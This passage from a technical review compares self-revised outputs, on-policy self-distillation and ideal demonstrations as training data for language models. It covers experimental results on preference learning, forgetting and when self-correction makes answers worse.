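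The DPO baseline looks weak, though. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the same chatbot conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs with SimPO. Their model scored 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 23.2 on Arena-Hard, slightly above SGPO on both. The comparison is rough because training and evaluation differed, but a better preference loss might have closed much of the gap between DPO and SGPO for Llama without any revisions.

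SGPO also uses more outside knowledge than "self-generated" suggests. GPT-4 Turbo is given a reference answer when it writes the reviser's targets. The trained reviser also receives references, which are the chosen answers from UltraFeedback's pairs. GPT-4 helped to select those answers, so although Lee and colleagues don't use the preference labels directly, the labels determined which answers became references. Removing the references at this stage lowered the AlpacaEval score only from 25.2 to 24.1, so the reviser doesn't depend on them much once it has learned from GPT-4 Turbo.

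Using one network as both policy and reviser seemed to help a great deal. On Qwen2.5-7B, two versions with a separate reviser scored only 6.6 and 11.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Lee and colleagues argue that a shared network produces revisions closer to what the policy would write. But sharing also means the policy has trained on GPT-4 Turbo's text before DPO begins, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

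A second round of revision and DPO raised Llama's raw AlpacaEval score from 26.2 to 34.5, but raised its length-controlled score only from 20.6 to 22.4. Qwen's length-controlled score fell from 25.2 to 23.6. Longer answers probably explain most of the second round's gains.

People can also revise answers themselves. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes annotators who compared two answers about an image and could then edit the chosen one to correct inaccuracies. In CLAIR, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo improves every answer. Meta also made pairs by having a language model add a subtle error, such as a wrong object or a calculation mistake, to a good answer and using the altered version as the rejected answer.

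### Training a model to work without its prompt

A preference pair labels a whole answer as better or worse than another, even if only a few words were wrong. Self-distillation can give a separate training signal for every token. It developed from context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present when it isn't.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic researchers wanted a model to behave like a good assistant without a long prompt before every conversation. Their prompt contained fourteen examples of a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). It worked, but it used up computation and space in the context. They could have fine-tuned the model on the fourteen conversations, but then it would have learned to produce text resembling the prompt,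 when they wanted the text that a model produces after reading the prompt. They trained it on this loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

$C$ is the prompt, $X$ is the text that follows, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss is zero when $p_\theta$ without the prompt gives the same probabilities as $p_0$ with it.

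*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how to train models to act as if they had been given a particular prompt. The researchers placed the prompt before passages of ordinary text and stored a 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities. They then trained models of several sizes to match these probabilities on the same passages without the prompt. Bai and colleagues left this step out of Constitutional AI because reinforcement learning improved the models much more.

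The extra context can also be the model's own reasoning. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a model works through a problem step by step and is then fine-tuned to give the final answer directly. The teacher and student start with identical weights, so the student can learn only what the teacher gained from its context.

### Using feedback to score the draft

On-policy self-distillation changes this recipe by using extra context specific to each prompt and text generated by the model in training instead of a fixed collection. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) credits three groups with proposing the same objective at about the same time. One was Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), who called their method SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

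The model first answers a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message from running its code. It then processes the same answer again with the feedback in its context. It writes nothing new at this stage. The algorithm only records the probability that each possible token would have at each position, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

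where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The model without the feedback is the student and the model with it is the teacher. Training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed within each update, since otherwise the loss could fall because the teacher had learned to ignore the feedback. *VASPO* (2026) gives a more general form, in which the extra context can be anything available during training and the developer can choose another measure of distance.

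In one example, the model is asked to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It ends the range at "n + 1", and the feedback is "Don't include n". Suppose that after "n" the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence at this token is about 1.15. Training lowers the probability of the plus sign, with a weight of $\log(0.2/0.9) = -1.5$, and raises that of the bracket, with a weight of $\log(0.8/0.1) = 2.1$. Where the feedback doesn't change the probabilities, the weights are zero and training doesn't change the answer.

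Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, is less specific because it gives every token in an answer the same score. It samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average. If two out of eight programs pass their tests, every token in those two gets 0.75 and every token in the others gets −0.25. If all eight fail, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

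### What the feedback should contain

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They varied what the teacher's context contained, and measured both the teacher's accuracy when it wrote its own solutions and the student's accuracy after training:

| Extra context | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
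| A correct solution from another of the model's attempts | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The correct solutions came from the model itself, so the only outside help was the result of running the code. Putting the failed attempt in the teacher's context made things worse, because the teacher tended to repeat it. The teacher's solutions produced the same output as the failed attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the attempt was left out.

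In their main experiment, SDPO, which uses feedback to score the original attempt, raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. They also tried the kind of imitation used in Constitutional AI, having the teacher write corrected solutions and fine-tuning the student on the successful ones. This reached only 42.7% and required twice as much text generation.

All these methods were trained and scored on the same 131 problems, with half of the tests available during training and all of them used for scoring. The comparison shows how well each method learns a fixed set of problems from feedback, which is easier than solving new ones. The science and tool-use experiments used separate test questions, and correct attempts served as feedback for failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% in these experiments, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Much of that lead comes from Olmo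 3 7B's chemistry accuracy, which was 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. GRPO did better in biology with both models tested.

The method depends on a model's ability to use feedback, and small models are worse at this. Its advantage over GRPO was slight for the smallest Qwen3 models, and GRPO did better on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training could also become unstable when the teacher always had the student's latest weights. That version reached 36.1% before it broke down, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and 49.3% for a teacher whose weights moved slowly toward the student's.

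### A model that writes its own feedback

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO: Self-Reflective Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, have the model write the feedback too. (Their method shares only its initials with the SRPO of Choi and colleagues.) The model attempts a task, learns whether it succeeded, and then writes a "reflection patch" of two to five bullet points about what went wrong and what to do differently. The teacher is the same model, given the patch followed by the original prompt, without the earlier attempt.

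The student writes a fresh answer without the patch. If $a_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $p$ is the patch, the reward for that token is

$$r_t=\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|p,x,a_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|x,a_{<t})$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model at the time of sampling. Averaged over possible tokens, this reward equals minus the KL divergence between the student and the teacher, so it has the same aim as SDPO's loss. The algorithm subtracts the answer's average reward from each token's reward and then makes a PPO-style update, which limits how far each step can move the policy.

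Suppose the rewards in a four-token answer are 0.1, 0, −1.5 and 0.2. Subtracting their average, −0.3, gives adjusted rewards of 0.4, 0.3, −1.2 and 0.5, so training mainly discourages the third token. If the patch had made every token less likely by the same factor, the adjusted rewards would all be zero. The method can therefore pick out the weak points in an answer, but it can't detect that an answer is uniformly bad.

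The conference abstract by Liu and colleagues describes the teacher's new attempts as targets for training, but the full paper uses them only as an optional check that the patch helps. The results for Qwen3-8B show why the difference matters:

| Training | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | WebShop (simulated online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Reflective Policy Optimization | 73.3 | 64.7 |
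| Imitating the teacher's attempts instead | 68.0 | 55.9 |
| Retrying with no reflection | 65.8 | 54.2 |
| Adding reflections without restarting the task | 66.3 | 52.8 |
| Reflections written by Qwen3-32B | 71.5 | 62.4 |

GRPO scored 68.0 on AIME. The test has only 30 problems, so a lead of 5.3 points is fewer than two problems. The WebShop results are better evidence, since that benchmark has thousands of tasks. Liu and colleagues also report beating distillation from a model they call Qwen3-72B by 0.8 points, which is too small a difference to mean much. (The original Qwen3 release had no model of that size, so the label may be a mistake.)

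They argue that standard reinforcement learning provides a fixed amount of information per attempt, while their method provides an amount that grows with the number of tokens. The number of training signals does grow this way, but the claim is misleading about where those signals come from. On a mathematics problem, the only outside information is whether the answer was right, and the rest of the reflection is the model's own diagnosis.

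GPT-4 rated 67% of 500 sampled reflections as useful. Among the unsuccessful ones, 42% gave generic advice such as checking the arithmetic, 35% misidentified the mistake, and 23% concerned problems that the model lacked the knowledge to solve. When the diagnosis is wrong, the teacher may well favour the wrong tokens, although Liu and colleagues call the reward "unhackable" because a high reward always means that the teacher favours the token.

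### When the student can't use what the teacher knows

Other versions of self-distillation give the teacher a complete solution. This avoids wrong diagnoses, but the student then imitates a teacher that has information it lacks. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of on-policy self-distillation, calls this an imitation gap. For example, in a game where a prize is behind one of two doors and a map shows which, a teacher that already knows the answer goes straight to the correct door. A student that imitates it without knowing the answer will open a door at random, and will never learn to read the map first.

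A teacher with the solution in its context has little reason to check a calculation or try a second method. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that training a model to imitate such a teacher can suppress verification and self-correction in models that reason at length. SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, which Hübotter and colleagues present as more efficient reasoning. The shorter reasoning was an advantage in their tests, but it could also leave out checks that harder problems need.

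Researchers have tried many alternatives to giving the teacher a full solution. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) lists a short brief about the problem, a solution to a different problem, and an answer that several of the model's own attempts agree on. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, the same extra information that harms student models trained to reason at length can help ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

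## Do revised outputs teach better than ideal examples?

Revised outputs have taught models better than ideal examples in several tests, mostly when the model already had the knowledge it needed and training compared the revision with the draft. Ideal examples do better when they contain facts or skills that the model lacks, and sometimes when the model is trained only to imitate them.

Suppose a model's draft says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. A revision can replace only the false claim and keep the opening and structure. A science writer's explanation might open with a question, compare sunlight to a rainbow and use almost none of the draft's wording. It is probably the better answer, but it also differs from the draft in many ways unrelated to the error, and the model can learn any of those differences in training.

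For DPO, part of this advantage follows exactly from the loss, which depends on $\log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x)$. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so if both answers begin "The sky is blue because", the terms for those five words are identical and cancel, and training acts only on what follows. The terms for words the answers share after they diverge cancel only roughly, because the preceding text differs.

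The model also already tends to assign fairly high probability to revisions it writes itself. Learning to produce them should change the model less, with less risk to its other abilities.

Ideal examples can supply what the model doesn't know. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, and the model got every question wrong. SFT on questions and answers about those disasters raised its accuracy to 80%. Revising its own answers could not have taught the model which regions the 2025 Myanmar earthquake affected.

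### GPT-4 Turbo revises an answer or starts afresh

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made the most direct comparison, building four preference datasets for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), the rejected answer is Llama's own and the chosen answer is GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of it. In another, "Stronger Preferred", the rejected answer is also Llama's, but the chosen answer is one GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. Because GPT-4 Turbo did the revising, the comparison tests revision but not self-revision.

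In one CLAIR example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants and a question about how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's draft counts two Paris restaurants in one line and three in the next. The revision corrects the count to three and keeps the outline. It also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so the changes aren't strictly minimal.

To check how much the paired answers had in common, the researchers calculated their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens found in both answers divided by the number found in either. It was 43.1% for CLAIR and 24.4% for Stronger Preferred. They then trained Llama on each dataset with five different losses. The table gives the gain in points with whichever loss worked best:

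| Dataset | Jaccard similarity | MixEval-Hard, June 2024 questions | MixEval-Hard, August 2024 questions | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.1% | +7.65 | +5.95 | +5.1 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24.4% | +2.45 | +5.05 | +7.0 |
| Better of two Llama answers, chosen by GPT-4 Turbo | 39.1% | +4.65 | +5.35 | +7.6 |
| Existing UltraFeedback pairs | 18.1% | +2.70 | +4.80 | +2.9 |

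The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo on the June questions. CLAIR led Stronger Preferred by 5.2 points on those questions but by only 0.9 on the August ones, and on AlpacaEval the fresh answers did better. The MixEval-Hard figures are also the best of 90 checkpoints per dataset (18 for each loss), so luck could have inflated them considerably. Averages over a whole training run are more reliable. With the best loss for each dataset, CLAIR's average gain was 2.4 points higher than Stronger Preferred's on the June questions and 1.7 points higher on the August ones. The advantage of revising looks real but smaller than the headline figure suggests.

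Which dataset wins also depends on the loss. These are the best gains on MixEval-Hard for three of the five:

| Loss | CLAIR, June | Stronger Preferred, June | CLAIR, August | Stronger Preferred, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | +7.65 | −1.70 | +5.95 | −4.85 |
| DPO | +0.55 | −5.00 | +5.05 | −3.10 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | +0.65 | +2.45 | +2.70 | +5.05 |

Revisions were much better for the two losses that compare answers, and fresh answers were better for imitation (SFT). The June results for SFT on CLAIR match those for SFT on the better of two Llama answers to the last decimal, so one set may have been copied by mistake, but the August results show the same pattern. This makes sense because SFT never uses the draft. A light revision is mostly text that Llama already writes, while a fresh answer contains more of what GPT-4 Turbo can do.

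DPO's weak June result on CLAIR may be due to likelihood displacement, which is worst when the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly, as it probably does with a draft and its revision. APO-zero gives some protection against this, which would explain why it gained so much more than DPO.

CLAIR supports only one of the two arguments for revisions. Llama assigned low probabilities to both GPT-4 Turbo's revisions and its fresh answers, and training on either dataset changed Llama's probabilities on held-out pairs in much the same way. The benefit therefore probably came from having fewer irrelevant differences within each pair, not from text that was easier for Llama to produce. Stronger Preferred also has the weakness that Curci and colleagues found in pairs from two fixed models, since a model may be able to identify the chosen answer from GPT-4 Turbo's style alone.

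### SGPO against fixed demonstrations

Lee and colleagues compared self-revisions with demonstrations more directly. Their method, SGPO, trains a model to prefer its revision to its draft, while SPIN trains it to always prefer a fixed demonstration to its own answer. On AlpacaEval 2 with length control, SPIN scored 5.5 with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.5 with Llama-3-8B, about the same as the SFT models it started from, while SGPO scored 25.2 and 20.6. However, this version of SPIN apparently ran for only one round, since all its rejected answers came from the starting model, whereas SPIN's creators ran four.

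SGPO and SPIN differ in more than the chosen answer, because SGPO first trains the model to revise, using text from GPT-4 Turbo. An intermediate version helps to separate the two effects. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Draft by the SFT model (SPIN) | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Demonstration | Draft by the model trained to revise | 15.0 | 10.2 |
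| Self-revision | Draft by the model trained to revise (SGPO) | 20.6 | 26.2 |

More than half of SGPO's lead appears before the preference pairs include any self-revisions. Replacing the demonstration with a self-revision then adds 5.6 points to the length-controlled score and 16 to the raw score, so training on the revisions also made the model's answers longer.

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to on-policy data, and they show that the revisions had lower perplexity than the demonstrations, as expected, since a model usually gives its own text low perplexity. But the revisions were also better answers. In about 70% of comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo judged that the revision improved on the draft more than the demonstration did. The "ideal" examples were UltraFeedback's chosen answers, most of which came from fairly weak models, and the reviser had the demonstration in its prompt. The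 5.6-point improvement therefore reflects some mixture of the revisions' closeness to the model's own writing and their quality.

### Refusals in the model's own words

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a small chatbot to refuse unsafe requests, neither involving a stronger model. The chatbot, from the Chinese video company Bilibili, has 1.9 billion parameters. Both methods used preference pairs with the SFT model's ordinary response as the rejected answer. In one, the chosen answer was a refusal from a collection written by people. In the other, it was the SFT model's own refusal, which they obtained by adding a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

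The human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. The self-generated ones taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects, so the team used them in the final model. Li and colleagues explain that the human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, and that forcing the model towards them caused the side effects.

The paper describes the result only in words, so the size of the effect is unknown. Perplexity may also not be the whole explanation. Stock refusals may be generic, in which case the pairs would teach the model to prefer a standard apology to almost anything. A refusal written for a particular request can mention what is wrong with it. Still, the case suits self-generated data well, because the model could already refuse when told to and only needed to do so without the instruction.

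### Why improbable text forces larger changes

SFT raises the logit of each target token with a weight of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The weight is 0.1 for a token the model gives a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for one it gives 0.01. An example full of improbable words therefore produces large gradients at almost every position, including where the wording is unfamiliar but no better.

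Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a more general account, based on how far the whole policy has to move. Suppose a model gives three explanations of the sky. It mentions scattered light 30% of the time, uses a correct rainbow comparison 10% of the time and blames the sea 60% of the time. There are many ways to make it always right:

| Policy | Scattered light | Rainbow | Sea | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
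|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| Keep only the model's correct answers | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Imitate demonstrations that all use the rainbow | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

Both trained policies are fully accurate, but the second has moved two and a half times as far from the original model. The researchers prove that discarding wrong answers and keeping the model's own proportions among the right ones gives the closest policy to the original that is always correct. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such policy the model can represent. That second proof assumes that the set of policies is convex, which isn't true of neural networks.

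To test whether distance matters, they trained a small network to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They measured how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothing, which it had learned earlier. The KL divergence from the starting model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%. In language models the KL divergence explained 71%. (The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, the reverse of the quantity in the proofs, but both directions did well on the digits.)

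The researchers then calculated which correct labels were closest to the starting network and trained on those with SFT. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. Fixed examples therefore do harm when they are far from what the model would have written, not because they are fixed.

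### Does training on a model's own text prevent forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct learned mathematics, science and tool use through reinforcement learning with almost no loss on six unrelated benchmarks. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing other abilities. On the science task, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried SimPO, with correct demonstrations as the chosen answers and another model's mistakes as the rejected ones. This caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. Training the model to imitate only its own correct answers, sampled afresh throughout training, caused roughly as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. On-policy text therefore reduced forgetting, while learning from bad examples made little difference to it.

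Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared reinforcement learning (GRPO) with SFT on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much stronger model than the ones they trained. Each cell gives the gain on the target task, then the average loss on other tasks:

| Model and target task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +25.2, lost 27.8 | +18.4, lost 3.4 |
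| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1, lost 38.5 | +14.6, gained 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5, lost 36.4 | +60.4, gained 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | +24.2, lost 5.6 | +17.0, lost 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4, lost 14.6 | +8.4, lost 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4, lost 29.2 | +29.2, gained 0.3 |

Strong demonstrations won by about seven points on instruction following with both models. Someone who needs only that skill might reasonably choose them, particularly with Qwen. Otherwise, they had severe drawbacks. After SFT on the puzzles, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero.

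Training a model on its own outputs can still cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues also had two small models imitate their own correct answers, all sampled before training began. This caused less forgetting than imitating the 70B model in three of six tests and more in the other three. GRPO lost at most 1.6 points in any of them. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch (each pass through the prompts) removed most of the forgetting, and target accuracy was about the same as with the 70B model's answers, or higher. This suggests that self-revision methods should generate new revisions as the model changes, as ARIES and SynPO do between rounds.

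The distance explanation is also less reliable here than in *RL's Razor*. Across all the small-model runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. On general knowledge, the smaller Qwen model diverged less when it imitated its own answers than when it imitated the 70B model's (3.0 against 9.2), but it forgot slightly more (14.0 points against 11.9).

The strongest contrary evidence concerns on-policy self-distillation. Hübotter and colleagues found that their version, SDPO, balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO and forgot less than SFT on the teacher's corrected answers, but they trained on a single task. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn.

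SDPO learned faster at first, raising the model's score on AIME competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the task sequence, SDPO's AIME score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score had dropped from 48.9% before training to 9.9%. A version whose teacher kept being updated towards the latest student collapsed to nearly zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. Wang and colleagues conclude that on-policy text isn't enough, because a training signal on every token also reinforces the teacher's mistakes and formatting habits.

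None of these forgetting experiments used written revisions in preference pairs. The model writes a revision with a draft in its context, so the revision may be further from the model's ordinary answers than a fresh sample. It is reasonable to infer that revisions should cause less forgetting than outside demonstrations, and the Bilibili result is consistent with this, but nobody has measured it properly.

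### When to use each kind of data

A developer can sometimes use both. Shenfeld and colleagues used on-policy self-distillation with the ideal example as the teacher's extra context, and prompted the teacher to answer in its own words. On a tool-use task, the teacher's distribution was 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the examples. SFT on the teacher's answers also worked better than SFT on the original examples, though not as well as the full on-policy method. This is fairly direct evidence that an ideal example teaches better once the model has reworded it.

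The approach needs a model that can use an example well. On science questions, self-distillation scored below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but four points above it with 7 billion parameters and seven points above it with 14 billion. A weak model may therefore learn more by copying good answers than by trying to improve its own, whereas copying is less useful and riskier for a model that already writes good answers.

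If the model lacks knowledge, that knowledge has to come from outside, but the model doesn't have to learn it by imitation. These are the accuracies on the questions about recent disasters, where an indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid that year:

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
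| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

If the model lacks a behaviour, the choice between revised outputs and ideal examples depends on whether a prompt can produce that behaviour. The Bilibili model could refuse when instructed, so its own refusals were enough to train on. Self-distillation also helped preserve a model's existing long reasoning. When Olmo-3-7B-Think learned medical questions from examples with no written reasoning, SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers by almost a third, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened answers by only about 9%. But Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty using self-distillation to teach step-by-step reasoning to a model that didn't already do it. A change that large probably needs demonstrations, or reinforcement learning with extensive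 exploration.

Which model does the revising matters as much as the format. In CLAIR, GPT-4 Turbo revises a small model's answer, and the revision can contain facts and skills that the small model lacks, so CLAIR has some of the advantages of ideal examples. So does SGPO, whose reviser learned from GPT-4 Turbo. A model that revises without outside help can add only what it can produce on a second attempt. That was enough to teach refusals, but it would not have been enough to teach a model about the Myanmar earthquake.

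## When does self-revision make the training data worse?

A model that revises its own answer without outside help receives no new facts between the draft and the revision. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer at first. The usual reply is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, a model that often says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea may still spot the error when told to check.

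Self-revision tends to make training data worse when the model is bad at judging answers. Such a model makes good drafts worse, or changes them without improving them, and training still treats every revision as better than the draft.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model gains by judging its own answers. A generator $f$ writes many answers, and a verifier $g$, which may be the same model, scores them. If $J$ is the average quality of a set of answers, the generation-verification gap is

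$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $\hat u_g$ is the verifier's score, and $w$ turns it into a weight, such as 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The gap is the quality of the answers the verifier keeps minus the quality of all the answers.

Suppose a share $p$ of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the right ones and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The gap is then

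$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If a fraction $p = 0.5$ of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability $a = 0.8$ and wrong ones with probability $b = 0.4$, then 67% of the accepted answers are right, about 17 points more than before filtering. The difference is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong ones more often.

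On GSM8K, filtering its own answers raised Llama-3 70B's accuracy from 74.2% to 78.1%, but Qwen-1.5 0.5B gained nothing from most ways of checking. Song and colleagues say small models in general gain nothing from most methods, but their results show small gains for Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B with most of them. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models gained from checking it. Qwen-2 72B went from 8.8% to 25.8% on 4×4 puzzles, while Qwen-2 7B gained nothing. On trivia questions, the gain was below one point for every model, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either.

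Newer evidence complicates the result on trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models could recognise a fact before they could state it, and for most of them this gap closed with more training. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it by damaging recall more than recognition. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real share prices and basketball scores. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, and a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to reject. When training replaced one fact with another, models also tended to accept both versions as correct, so a model trained this way could leave an outdated claim in its draft.

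A positive gap is also not quite enough for revision, because the gap measures how well a model selects answers, whereas a reviser has to write a better answer.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training a model on its own outputs can't create information, but can make existing knowledge easier to use. It does this by concentrating probability on the answers that the model already rates highly, which they call sharpening.

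The simplest rating is the log-probability that the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives to the whole answer. If this takes the place of the reward in the usual objective with a KL penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model explains the sky's colour by scattered light 50% of the time, by the sea 30% and with a rainbow comparison 20%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula cubes these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 17% and 5%. If the first two starting probabilities were swapped, the false sea explanation would rise to 78%.

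Sharpening therefore helps only if the model tends to rate better answers higher, which it often does. Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question from seven models on six tasks, and keeping the most probable answer often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved the models they tried. Their guarantee for this kind of fine-tuning requires the starting model to give good answers enough probability to appear in the samples.

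When ratings don't match quality, training can widen the gap. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found that models rewarding themselves in reinforcement learning over-rewarded confident mistakes, which made those mistakes more likely in later rounds.

### Changing right answers to wrong ones

Huang, Chen and colleagues had models review their answers and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama-2 70B's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the process once an answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With that rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

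Another apparent gain from revision was due to unclear instructions. On a task of writing text that includes a given list of concepts, revision raised a model's score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the researchers stated the requirements clearly in the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

More recent models do better, particularly on tasks where they can check an answer step by step. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on Boolean formulas, where the task is to find values that make a formula true, and on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning questions. The table gives accuracy before and after revision, in per cent:

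| Model | Boolean formulas | BBEH, multiple choice | BBEH questions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 2.9 |

On the formulas, no model made more than 2.1% of its answers worse by revising them. Revision did the most harm in Codenames, a word-association game with no single right move. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote over several independent answers, so revision may not be the best use of the extra computation even where it improves answers.

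Open models still have trouble. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 of them and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Much depends on how often the first answer is right:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)\times\text{recovery rate} - A\times\text{harm rate}$$

Self-revision makes the training data worse when it spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers (the recovery rate) and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones (the harm rate). But 89.3% of its initial answers were right, so revision lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. With the same recovery and harm rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would have gained almost 15 points. A reviser that was useful early in training can therefore become harmful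 as the model's first answers improve.

These errors matter more in training data than in a single conversation. Llama-3.1-70B fixed 122 wrong answers and made 159 correct ones wrong. If a developer had always marked the revision as chosen and the draft as rejected, 57% of those 281 preference pairs would have had reversed labels. Geng and colleagues found that reversing the labels on useful pairs turned a gain into a loss.

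### Higher scores for the model's own style

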